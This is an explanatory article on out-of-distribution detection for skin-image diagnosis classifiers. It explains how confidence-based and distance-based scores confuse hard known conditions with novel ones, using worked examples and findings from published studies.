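# Out-of-distribution detection in skin-image diagnosis: telling hard known cases from new conditions

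## Known conditions, new conditions and the scores meant to tell them apart

Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify inputs unlike those a model was trained on. In skin-image diagnosis, the model is usually a classifier that takes photographs of a patient's skin and returns the name of a condition from a fixed list. Conditions on the list are called known, or in-distribution (ID). All others are called novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), and the classifier cannot name them correctly. An OOD score is a number computed for each image that should be high when the patient has a novel condition, so that a clinician can step in. But it also tends to be high for known conditions that are hard to recognise.

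Many patients have a condition that isn't on a classifier's list. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) built a test from 14,427 cases in a collection covering 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Their list held the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each, including acne, eczema, psoriasis and melanoma. Those 26 made up around 80% of cases in the original collection. The rest were cases of rarer conditions, 199 of which appeared in the test, some with a single case.

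"Rarer" means rarer in that collection. Rosacea, shingles and scabies were all off the list, though dermatologists would not consider them exotic. Whether a condition is novel depends on how the list is drawn up. Guha Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, note that the user can set the cut-off at a number other than 100. Raising it can change a condition from known to novel.

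### From photograph to label

The first stage of the classifier is the encoder, a neural network that turns an image into features, which are numbers that summarise the image in whatever way helped to tell the training conditions apart. In Guha Roy and colleagues' system, a case can have up to six photographs. The encoder processes each one, the network averages the results, and a further layer reduces the average to 512 features. For each condition, the last layer multiplies these features by learned weights, then adds the products and a constant to get a single number called the logit.

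A function called softmax then converts the logits into class probabilities. For a plain classifier with 26 conditions and logits z₁ to z₂₆, the probability of the first condition is

exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₂₆)),

and the classifier returns the condition with the highest probability. The division makes the 26 probabilities add up to one, so there is no share left over for "something else". Absolute size drops out as well. With three conditions, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and logits of −3, −4 and −5 give exactly the same ones, because only the differences between logits count.

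*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier may confidently label the airplane a cat or a dog if it has a feature that separates the two animals. A skin classifier whose list of conditions omits rosacea has the same problem, except that rosacea really does resemble a condition on the list. Developers can add a "none of these" output, but they then need training images for it.

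### Four kinds of image

For a classifier with the 26-condition list, the images that arrive in use fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of image | Example | Is the condition listed? | Can the classifier be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy known case | Typical psoriasis: a sharply edged, scaly plaque on an elbow | Yes | Yes, and it usually is |
| Hard known case | An early melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole | Yes | Yes, but it often is not |
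| Novel condition that resembles a known one | Rosacea, whose bumps on the face look like acne | No | No |
| Irrelevant image | A photograph of a car | No | No |

Researchers call the rosacea photograph near-OOD and the car far-OOD. There is no sharp line between the two, and some new conditions are very close to known ones. In the data of Guha Roy and colleagues, the known conditions include allergic contact dermatitis and eczema, while irritant contact dermatitis and infected eczema count as new. A detector that always rejects cars would probably have much more trouble with pairs like these.

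Known cases can be hard for several reasons. Some listed conditions look alike. Actinic keratosis, a rough patch on sun-damaged skin, can pass for an early squamous cell carcinoma, and both are listed. Some cases look unusual for their condition, such as a melanoma that lacks brown pigment and looks like a pink bump. Some listed conditions have few training images. A condition could be listed with 100 cases, and Guha Roy and colleagues set aside about a fifth for validation and testing, which left only about 80 for training. Some photographs are poor because of blur, bad light or distance.

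When training images are scarce, a hard known condition can be much like a new one. A condition with 100 cases counts as known and one with 99 as novel, but there is no reason to expect the classifier to behave very differently on the two.

### A new condition or a new camera

Images can also differ from the training set even when every diagnosis is a known one, for example because a clinic buys a new camera or an assistant starts taking photos from further away. The literature mostly treats this acquisition shift as covariate shift, which Li and colleagues define as a change that preserves the label, in contrast to semantic shift, which introduces a class that was absent from training.

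The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) divides the field a little differently, grouping seven things that can change between training and use into three kinds of shift. Contextual shift is a change of imaging technique or body area, and also includes non-medical pictures. Semantic shift is the appearance of a new disease. Covariate shift is a change in viewing angle, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group.

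The division is useful because each category calls for a different response. Hong and colleagues would reject a contextual mismatch, since any prediction for it is meaningless. They would have a physician label images of a new disease so that developers can later add them to the model's training. For covariate shift, they want a training set varied enough for the model to handle it. An OOD score that only measures how much an image differs from the training images doesn't show which response is needed. For example, a blurred photograph of eczema is both an acquisition shift and a hard known case, and taking a sharper photograph may be enough.

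Skin images also differ in the device used to take them. Dermoscopic images come from a dermatoscope, which has a magnifying lens and strong lighting that reduces reflection from the skin's surface and shows structures deeper down. Clinicians often use it on pigmented lesions such as moles and suspected melanomas. Clinical photographs come from ordinary cameras. Guha Roy and colleagues used clinical photographs that medical assistants had taken with consumer-grade cameras, with wide variation in body part, background, angle and light. They point out that the standard dermoscopic datasets cover only a handful of pigmented conditions, and that the images are well lit, magnified and free of background clutter. This makes both diagnosis and OOD detection relatively easy, they note. Rashes, hair loss and nail conditions fall outside such datasets. A good result on dermoscopic images is therefore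 weak evidence that a tool will work on phone pictures from patients or general practitioners.

### One score, one cut

There are two common ways to compute an OOD score. A confidence-based score uses the classifier's outputs, such as how low its highest class probability is. A distance-based score measures how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. Both give a single number, and the usual decision rule, as Hong and colleagues write it, flags the image if that number is above a threshold and lets it pass if not.

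A single threshold gives only two outcomes, so it cannot separate four kinds of image. Suppose that the psoriasis in the table scores 0.1, the rosacea 0.5, the melanoma 0.6 and the car 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 flags only the car, and any threshold low enough to flag the rosacea, such as 0.4, also flags the melanoma. If the rosacea and melanoma scores were swapped, a threshold of 0.55 would perfectly separate listed conditions from everything else, but the melanoma would be accepted just as the psoriasis is, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. A second threshold would create a middle band, which helps only if hard known cases reliably score within the band and new conditions reliably score above it.

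Hong and colleagues suggest why hard known cases and new conditions get confused. They treat a prediction's total uncertainty as the sum of three parts: one from the data themselves, such as noise or overlap between classes; one from the fit between the model and its training data; and one from the mismatch between the new image and the training set. Only the mismatch relates to novelty, but any of the three can make the total large.

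Li and colleagues go further, arguing that a classifier trained only on listed classes is the wrong tool for detecting new conditions, because its uncertainty concerns which listed label to assign and can be low even when the image shows an unlisted condition. They grant that scores based on this uncertainty sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks, but say that some of the errors will remain even with a better scoring formula. This is a weaker and more plausible claim than saying the scores are useless.

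### AUROC and the two meanings of a false positive

OOD scores are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen known case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, which many papers write as 50% and 100%. AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it is little help to a clinic that has to choose a threshold.

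The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, often written FPR95, is measured at a fixed threshold. The evaluator sets this threshold so that the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive cases, then reports the share of negative cases that the detector wrongly calls positive. However, papers differ on which class is positive.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats known images as the positives, so its false positive rate is the share of outside images that the detector accepted as known. The paper reports that its method, ODIN, cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of everyday-image datasets. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats outside images as the positives, so its false positive rate is the probability that a known image raises a false alarm. In a skin clinic,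 the first rate would measure how often the detector missed new conditions, and the second how often it flagged patients with listed conditions.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem while testing detectors on pictures of ships in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*. They found that papers citing one another switch between the two definitions without saying so, and they proposed a separate name for each. Papers still differ in which definition they use. In May 2026, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* still treated known samples as positive. Two months later, *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, treated anomalous samples as positive, even though it cites Liang and colleagues for the metric and they treat known samples as positive.

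AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, as long as the score's direction is reversed when the classes are swapped, because every comparison between a known and a novel case comes out as before. FPR95 can change greatly, and hard known cases are one reason. Suppose higher scores indicate novelty, and that of 100 known cases, 80 are easy and score 0.1 and 20 are hard and score 0.8, while 100 novel cases all score 0.5. The AUROC is 0.80. If novel cases are the positives, a threshold just under 0.5 catches all of them and flags the 20 hard known cases, so FPR95 is 20%. If known cases are the positives, the threshold must rise to 0.8 to accept at least 95% of them as known. Every novel case is then accepted too, so FPR95 is 100%.

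The best system of Guha Roy and colleagues, a combination of five models, reached an AUROC of 83.0% and an FPR95 of 61.4%, but they do not state which class is positive. Their test set had 1,192 known and 937 novel cases. If novel cases are positive, the system wrongly flags about 732 known cases when set to catch 95% of the novel ones. If known cases are positive, it misses about 575 novel cases when set to accept 95% of the known ones. Either result would be a concern, and the two would need quite different remedies.

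The terms "false alarm rate" and "miss rate" are safer to use because they do not depend on which class is called positive. The false alarm rate is the share of known cases that the score flags at a given threshold, and the miss rate is the share of novel cases that it lets pass. A clinic can set its false alarm rate using only known cases, which it has in quantity. To set its miss rate, it needs novel cases in advance, and the ones that turn up later may be different.

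### Two questions behind a deferral

Deferral means withholding the classifier's answer and passing the case to a clinician. In its simplest form, which Guha Roy and colleagues use, the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and defers when it is below. Such a rule can be used to judge whether the condition is one the classifier was trained on, or to predict whether the classifier's answer will be right.

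A diagnosis is always wrong if the condition is not on the list, and it can be wrong even if the condition is listed. The five-model system named the correct condition in 76.3% of the 1,192 known test cases and got roughly 280 wrong. A perfect detector of unlisted conditions would flag the 937 novel cases but let those 280 wrong answers go out to patients, while a perfect detector of wrong answers would flag both groups, about 1,220 cases in total.

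A high OOD score on a known case that the classifier gets wrong is hardly a problem for someone who only wants to stop wrong answers, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants to find unlisted conditions, perhaps to refer those patients elsewhere or to extend the list. If the classifier gets a hard known case right, a high score is a false alarm for both.

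## Why confidence-based scores flag hard known cases

The four commonly used confidence-based scores are computed from the same logits in different ways, and all four can fail to distinguish new conditions from known ones that are hard to tell from one another.

### Four scores from the same logits

Let z₁ to z_K be the logits for K listed conditions and p₁ to p_K the softmax probabilities. With natural logarithms, and with signs chosen so that a higher score means "more likely to be novel", the scores are:

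- Highest class probability: 1 − max p
- Entropy: −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)
- Maximum logit: −max z
- Energy: −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The highest class probability depends only on how far the leading condition is ahead of all the others combined. Entropy depends on how the probability is spread over all K conditions, and ranges from zero when one condition has all of it to log K when they share it equally. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so neither score depends on it.

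The other two scores keep the absolute size. The maximum logit uses only the leading condition, while energy uses the whole list through a quantity called the log-sum-exp. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, describe the log-sum-exp as essentially a smooth version of the maximum logit. It can exceed the maximum logit by at most log K, which is about 3.3 for a list of 26 conditions. The gap between the two gives the highest class probability exactly:

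log(max p) = max z − log-sum-exp.

The table applies these formulas to invented logits for a classifier whose only classes are eczema, psoriasis and acne. It shows the raw quantities, so low values suggest novelty in every column except entropy.

| Image | Logits (eczema, psoriasis, acne) | Highest class probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear eczema | 5.7, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
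| Eczema that could be psoriasis | 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Blurred eczema | 1, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Scabies (novel) | 5, 4.5, 4.1 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Shingles (novel) | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The eczema that could be psoriasis has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and the scabies has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The highest class probability is the same for both, so no threshold on it can separate them. Entropy is correctly higher for the scabies, because its probability is spread over three conditions rather than two. But the blurred eczema has a higher entropy than either novel condition. A hard known case can resemble more of the listed conditions than a novel case does.

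Energy, by contrast, does not pick out ambiguity, because the clear eczema and the eczema that could be psoriasis both have a log-sum-exp of about 5.7. This is arguably an advantage for finding novel conditions, since energy does not flag the ambiguous eczema. But the scabies also comes to 5.7, so energy does not flag it either. Energy does flag the shingles, whose logits are all small, but it also flags the blurred eczema for the same reason. Energy works well only if novel conditions tend to produce small logits and known ones do not, and nothing in the formula ensures that.

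### Doubt about the label, doubt about the list

Li and colleagues distinguish "label uncertainty", doubt about which listed label is correct, from "OOD uncertainty", doubt about whether the image belongs to the training distribution. Scores computed from logits measure label uncertainty, but researchers use them to estimate OOD uncertainty. As a result, the scores can wrongly flag known images with high label uncertainty and miss novel images with low label uncertainty.

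High label uncertainty on a known image need not be a defect in the classifier. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −log p for whichever label the training set records. Suppose that 70% of the training images with a certain appearance have the label eczema and 30% have the label psoriasis. If the classifier gives such images a probability q of eczema, its average penalty is

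−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. Being 70% confident is therefore the best the classifier can do on these images. Collecting more of them would only make the 70% more precise, unless the new images showed some detail that settled the diagnosis.

The training set contains no scabies images, so training never penalises the classifier for high confidence on them. If its confidence on a scabies image is low, that is a by-product of learning to separate eczema, psoriasis and acne.

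Wrong labels in the training set also make outside images harder to detect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, using labels from crowd workers. With only 9% of the labels wrong, the median AUROC for detecting outside images fell by more than 5%. They point out that labels in medical imaging are inherently subjective, so clean labels may not be available there.

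### Known images with more than one valid label

Li and colleagues tested the first kind of failure on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. Many of the photographs show objects from several categories, so more than one label would be correct. The researchers identified these photographs using an earlier project in which people annotated how many labels fit each image.

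They then examined five models. Four were trained on ImageNet: two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). The fifth, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was first trained on an internet-scale collection. Across a variety of scores, average uncertainty was significantly higher on images with several valid labels than on other known images. The scores separated these multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the ImageNet list, with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

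These are natural images, so the comparison with skin is imperfect. A photograph of a desk with a screen and a keyboard has two correct labels, while a rash that could be eczema or psoriasis usually has one, which can't be determined from the photograph. Softmax splits the probability in both cases, so the same weakness should appear in skin images, but there is no reason to expect the same 0.6.

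Humblot-Renaux and colleagues come closer to the clinical problem because they examined known images that the classifier got wrong. They trained 396 classifiers, applied 20 OOD scores to each and tested them against seven sets of outside images. Besides the usual AUROC, they calculated separate AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified known images, each against the outside images. When the score was the highest class probability, the median AUROC for misclassified images was about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. No score based only on logits or probabilities had a median above 0.55.

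Most of the outside images in that experiment were nothing like the known ones, and the classifiers had been trained from scratch. The researchers therefore ran a harder version with bird species and aircraft models. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on half of the classes, and used the other half as novel classes. All 20 scores still did poorly at separating misclassified known images from novel ones. Telling a new bird species from known ones is a fairly good analogue of telling a new rash from known ones, though the researchers had added artificial label errors for part of this test.

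A high overall AUROC can hide poor separation of misclassified known images from new conditions. The overall figure averages the AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified known images, weighted by each group's share. If those AUROCs are 0.93 and 0.50, a classifier with 95% accuracy gets an overall AUROC of 0.91, and one with 76% accuracy, roughly that of Guha Roy and colleagues' five-model system, gets 0.83. Because the AUROC for each group is the same in both cases, the difference comes only from the number of mistakes.

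This also explains the common advice to improve OOD detection by building a more accurate classifier, since higher accuracy tends to go with higher AUROC. But if AUROC rises because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the test set, the remaining mistakes are still as hard to tell from new conditions as before.

### Confident answers on novel images

The opposite failure occurs when a model confidently labels a novel image. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues found that the scores separated the "Striped" class in a collection of texture photographs from known ImageNet images no better than chance. They also tested four scores (highest class probability, entropy, maximum logit and energy) on 14 models. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known images, these scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average.

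Some of this overconfidence comes from the structure of the network. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of OOD scores on photographs of plant diseases, cites a 2019 theoretical result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can give arbitrarily high softmax confidence to outside inputs. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a network built with it is made of linear pieces. On a straight line leading far away from the training data, each logit eventually changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top logit and the rest usually keeps growing. Real photographs cannot go arbitrarily far, because pixel values have limits. For skin images, a more likely cause of overconfidence is that a novel condition shares the features that separate two listed ones.

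In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) found that irrelevant objects can also raise a model's softmax confidence, partly because of correlations in the training data. They divided a dermatology dataset into images with and without a ruler, and treated the ruler as the out-of-distribution feature. A ruler does not change the diagnosis, so this is evidence about acquisition shift, but it shows that an unfamiliar element in a skin image can raise confidence when it should lower it.

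Wrong labels for conditions missing from the training data can be harmful, whatever the model's confidence. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, 2022) reports on an international challenge whose test images included categories missing from the training data. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the images from those categories as malignant, which in a clinic would mean many unnecessary biopsies. This figure covers only the labels, so it doesn't show how many of these errors a confidence threshold would have caught.

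### Melanomas, moles and two unseen keratoses

An early dermatology experiment produced both problems. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained models to tell melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles). The models matched or exceeded dermatologists on standard measures. The researchers then showed a representative model images of actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, two conditions absent from its training. Seborrheic keratosis is a harmless growth that can look like melanoma.

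The model was less confident on the keratoses, which were new to it, than on nevi. But its confidence on the keratoses did not differ significantly from its confidence on melanomas (P = 0.754 for actinic and 0.480 for seborrheic keratosis), though a larger sample might have revealed a difference. The pattern fits the argument of Li and colleagues well, because the model's confidence on the new conditions was similar to its confidence on melanomas, the hard known class, and lower than its confidence on nevi, the easy one. In a clinic that used this model, a confidence threshold low enough to leave most melanomas unflagged would also have left most of the keratoses unflagged.

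Switching from the highest class probability to entropy would have made no difference. With only two classes, entropy falls whenever the highest class probability rises, so both scores put the images in the same order.

Young and colleagues also trained models to abstain using the gambler's loss, a training penalty that gives a model the option of declining to answer. These models did not reject the keratoses more often than melanomas, and they were no better than ordinary models at choosing which predictions to withhold (P = 0.327). A likely reason is that the training data contained only melanomas and nevi, so the models could learn which of those were hard but had no examples of other conditions.

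The model's confidence was also too high in general. From its performance on the validation set, the researchers expected 90.7% accuracy on photographs from a teledermatology service and got 77.2%. They had already calibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right, but the adjustment did not carry over to images from elsewhere.

These results come from older models, and newer encoders may separate keratoses from melanomas better. Later studies do not always include the images needed to check. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* validated a three-class tool for emergency departments, but its external test set had no lookalike conditions from outside those three classes, so the study could not determine whether a confidence threshold would catch them.

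### Why rare known conditions get low confidence

A known condition can also get low confidence because the training set contains few examples of it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) used 26,400 training images of seven known conditions. Of these images, 15,609 (59%) showed nevi, 496 showed squamous cell carcinoma, 187 showed dermatofibroma (a firm, harmless lump) and 184 showed vascular lesions.

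Class imbalance explains part of the effect. The training set has about 83 nevi for every dermatofibroma. If a certain appearance is equally common in both conditions, a classifier that reproduces these frequencies gives dermatofibroma a probability of about 1%. The probability reaches 50% only if the appearance is 83 times as common in dermatofibromas as in nevi. The probability of nevus reaches 99% if the appearance is just slightly more common in nevi. Ordinary nevi therefore easily get high confidence scores, while a fairly typical dermatofibroma may get a low one.

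Developers can counter this by showing the classifier rare conditions more often during training, as Mohseni and colleagues did. That corrects the frequencies, but the classifier must still learn how much dermatofibromas vary from only 187 of them. Confidence also depends on how distinctive a condition looks, so a rare but unmistakable one might still score high.

Mohseni and colleagues plotted the softmax probabilities for each condition and found that some conditions had much higher ranges than others. They concluded that with a single threshold for all conditions, the false alarms come from the under-represented ones. The overall false alarm rate can hide this. Their test set had 1,892 images of known conditions, of which 106 showed dermatofibroma, a vascular lesion or squamous cell carcinoma, which is a cancer. At a 5% false alarm rate, the score would flag about 95 known images. In the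 worst case, all 95 could come from those three conditions, so the score would flag about nine in ten of their images while the overall rate still looked acceptable.

A remedy called BinaryHeads replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each condition. The probabilities no longer have to add up to one, so all of them can be low at once. The system discards every condition whose probability is below that condition's own threshold and returns the most probable of those left. If none is left, it labels the image novel.

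To set the thresholds, the researchers picked a condition at random, moved its threshold to the value that gave the best balanced accuracy on validation images, and repeated this until the thresholds stopped changing. Balanced accuracy is the average of each condition's accuracy, so dermatofibroma counts as much as nevus.

BinaryHeads had higher balanced accuracy than a single threshold on either the highest class probability or energy, and similar plain accuracy. On the full test set, it reached 58.1% balanced accuracy and 65.2% plain accuracy, counting novel images as a separate class. The condition-specific thresholds improved balanced accuracy slightly even when the test set had no novel images, but they reduced plain accuracy when novel images were few. Setting the thresholds without any novel examples lowered each measure by less than half a percentage point, which matters for clinics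 without such examples.

The experiment included only one novel condition, actinic keratosis, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would handle a wide range of unlisted diseases. With separate thresholds, lowering the one for dermatofibroma reduces false alarms on real dermatofibromas, but it also accepts any unlisted condition that looks a little like one. Separate thresholds spread false alarms more evenly across conditions, but a hard known case and a novel lookalike can still get the same score within a single condition.

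### What the scores do well

Confidence-based scores remain competitive after a decade of more elaborate methods. *In or Out?* (2023), which cleaned up the test sets used with ImageNet, found that many OOD detectors do not consistently outperform the highest class probability. Despite their criticism, Li and colleagues agree that simple scores like this one tend to match the best results, even on more sophisticated benchmarks. These scores also require little extra computation, since the classifier has already computed the logits.

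Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that misclassified known images and novel ones tend to get similar scores. If the aim is to stop wrong answers, this is close to what is needed, provided that correctly classified images score lower. The researchers ask whether many OOD detectors would be better used to detect classification failures.

Evidence from eye screening supports using uncertainty to decide which images to refer. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks to find diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. They ran each image through the network many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the variation in its answers as the measure of uncertainty. When they referred the most uncertain 20% of images, accuracy on the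 rest rose to at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they referred the same number at random.

The most uncertain images came disproportionately from the disease stages on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased", and from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye. At one threshold, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images and about 8% of the images the system kept. A doctor would probably want to see both kinds of case.

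The ordinary softmax output did much worse. Leibig and colleagues converted it to entropy and used that to choose which images to refer. For detecting mild disease, this did worse than random selection at referral rates up to about 30%. A plain confidence score is therefore not guaranteed to find errors, and a clinic would need to check whether it does so on its own patients.

The researchers also tested their better measure of uncertainty on unfamiliar images by giving the networks everyday photographs from ImageNet. On the easier task of detecting moderate disease, uncertainty was somewhat higher for these photographs than for retinal images. On the harder task, uncertainty was already so high for retinal images that the photographs stood out less and could be mistaken for hard known cases.

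In the emergency-department dermatology study, requiring a highest class probability of at least 0.80 let 94% of images through and deferred two of the classifier's four errors. One of the errors that got through had a recorded probability of 1.00, so none of the thresholds tested would have deferred it. Four errors are too few to estimate a rate, but this one shows that a classifier can also be highly confident about a hard known case.

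A case that is hard for the classifier may be easy for the clinician who receives it. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* found only a low correlation between an algorithm's confidence and that of dermatologists. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 on the lesions where they felt least sure to 0.90 where they felt most sure. On the same groups of lesions, the algorithm's rose only from 0.75 to 0.82. Deferring a known case to a dermatologist because the classifier has low confidence can therefore be worthwhile, since the dermatologist may recognise it at once.

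## Why distance-based scores flag unusual known cases

Distance-based scores don't depend on which label fits best, so an image of eczema that could equally be psoriasis won't necessarily score high. If the two conditions lie side by side in the feature space, an image between them is close to both. The known cases that score high are unusual ones, such as a melanoma without pigment, and ordinary cases of conditions that vary a lot from patient to patient.

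### Mahalanobis distance, step by step

The best-known distance-based score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group relative to how much the data vary in that direction. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) sets out the usual method, which uses an image's features, f, taken from just before the classifier's last layer.

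1. For each listed condition c, average the features of its training images to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training image the mean of its own condition, and use all these deviations together to estimate one covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. For a new image, compute the squared distance (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) to every class mean. The smallest of these is the OOD score.

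The formula in the third step is easier to read after a change of axes. The covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which the training deviations are uncorrelated. If a₁ to a_D are the new image's displacements from the class mean along those D directions, and λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the training deviations, the squared distance is

a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … + a_D²/λ_D.

A displacement of a given size therefore raises the distance score much more in a direction where known cases hardly vary than in one where they vary a lot.

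Conditions share one covariance mostly out of necessity. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own. In the skin classifier of Guha Roy and colleagues, for example, a covariance matrix for the 512 features contains 131,328 separate numbers, but the rarest listed conditions had about 80 training cases. The deviations of 80 cases from their mean span at most 79 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 433 would be exactly zero. The distance formula divides by this variance, so the distance would be undefined.

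### A rare condition with a wide spread

An example with a single feature shows the drawback of sharing one variance across conditions. Suppose that eczema makes up 99% of the training images and the feature has variance 1 among them. Cutaneous lupus, a rarer listed condition with a more varied appearance, makes up the other 1% and has variance 4. The shared variance is then 1.03, or about 1, because there are too few lupus cases to raise it much. Suppose also that the two means are far enough apart that each known case is closest to the mean of its own condition.

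| Case | Distance from the nearest mean | Squared distance with the shared variance of 1 | Squared distance with the condition's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema, one standard deviation out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lupus, two standard deviations out | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Novel condition near eczema | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Novel condition near lupus | 3 | 9 | 2.25 |

The lupus case is only moderately unusual for lupus, yet it scores 16, while the novel case near eczema scores only 9. If both conditions follow a normal distribution, a threshold just under 9, low enough to catch the novel case, would flag about 0.3% of eczema cases and 13% of lupus cases, even though the overall false alarm rate would be only 0.4%.

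With a separate variance for each condition, the novel case near eczema correctly scores higher (9) than the lupus case (4). But the score of a novel case near lupus also falls to 2.25, so the detector would miss any unlisted disease that resembles a condition that varies a lot. When a novel condition lies inside the spread of a known one, any choice of variance will either flag unusual known cases or miss novel ones.

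Real features depart from the shared-covariance model, although the evidence comes from everyday photographs. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) argues that a classifier's final features fan out from the origin, with each class in its own direction, so the classes cannot all have the same covariance. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein simulated the feature-vector lengths that each class would have if the fitted Gaussians were right, compared them with the real lengths, and concluded that networks severely violate this assumption. The score's performance varied strongly from model to model, which they linked to variation in feature length.

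Rescaling every feature vector to the same length makes the features fit the shared-covariance model better, but it does not give rare conditions more training images. To check whether rare skin conditions really have a wider spread than the shared covariance allows, a developer would have to compute the false alarm rate separately for each condition. Some rare conditions may look so uniform that the shared covariance overstates their spread.

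### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score is the straight-line distance from the new image's features to those of its k-th closest training image, whatever that image's condition. It uses no means or covariances and makes no assumption about the shape of a class. A condition can therefore form a long streak or several separate clumps, and its typical cases will still have close neighbours. For example, psoriasis on the elbow and psoriasis on the scalp can form separate clumps, whereas a single class mean would fall between them.

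A score based on the distance to the kth-nearest training image depends on how densely the training images fill the space. Suppose 1,000 eczema cases are evenly spread over 10 units of a single feature, and 20 lupus cases are evenly spread over another 10 units some way off. With k = 10, a new eczema case in the middle of its range is about 0.05 units from its tenth neighbour, while a new lupus case in the middle of its range is 2.5 units from its tenth neighbour. A condition absent from the training data that lies half a unit beyond the edge of the eczema range scores about 0.6. The typical lupus case therefore gets a much higher novelty score than the condition that is actually new.

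A single-feature example exaggerates the effect of rarity. In a space with d independent directions, the distance to the neighbours grows with the d-th root of the drop in density. With 20 directions, a condition that has 50 times fewer images and the same spread gets distances only about 22% longer, whereas doubling the spread in every direction still doubles the distances. For real encoders, how much a condition varies probably matters more than how rare it is. However, if a condition has fewer than k training images, the k-th neighbour of a new image of it must belong to another condition.

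### Why low density does not make an image novel

Both scores roughly measure density, meaning how common features like an image's own are among known images. The squared Mahalanobis distance rises as the density of the nearest fitted Gaussian falls, and neighbours are further away where training images are sparse. Li and colleagues show why an image in a sparse region is not necessarily novel.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is novel are

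(share of novel cases / share of known cases) × p(x | novel) / p(x | known).

A low p(x | known) raises the odds that image x shows a new condition only if p(x | novel) is higher. A density score estimates only p(x | known), so it can't be used alone to make that comparison.

Li and colleagues use an example with one feature, which is normally distributed with mean 0 in known cases and mean 2 in novel ones, both with variance 1. Images at −2 and +2 have the same density among known cases, so any score based on that density gives them the same value. But novel cases are common around +2 and almost absent around −2. If known and novel cases are equally frequent, the image at +2 has an 88% chance of being novel, while the image at −2 has a chance of about 0.2% and is almost certainly an unusual known case.

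In this example, even a perfect model of the known cases is therefore a poorer detector than a deliberately wrong one. Ranking images by their true density under the known distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking them by how far they lie to the right gives 0.92, the best possible. A density model produces the second ranking only if its centre lies very far to the left, where it no longer describes the known cases.

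Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. They fitted the Mahalanobis model to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the model's covariance with one that treats every direction alike. As they did so, the model fit known images steadily worse but detected images from unlisted classes steadily better. They tested one network and one set of novel images, and the direction of the effect might differ elsewhere, but the result shows that modelling the listed conditions more faithfully does not always improve detection of the others.

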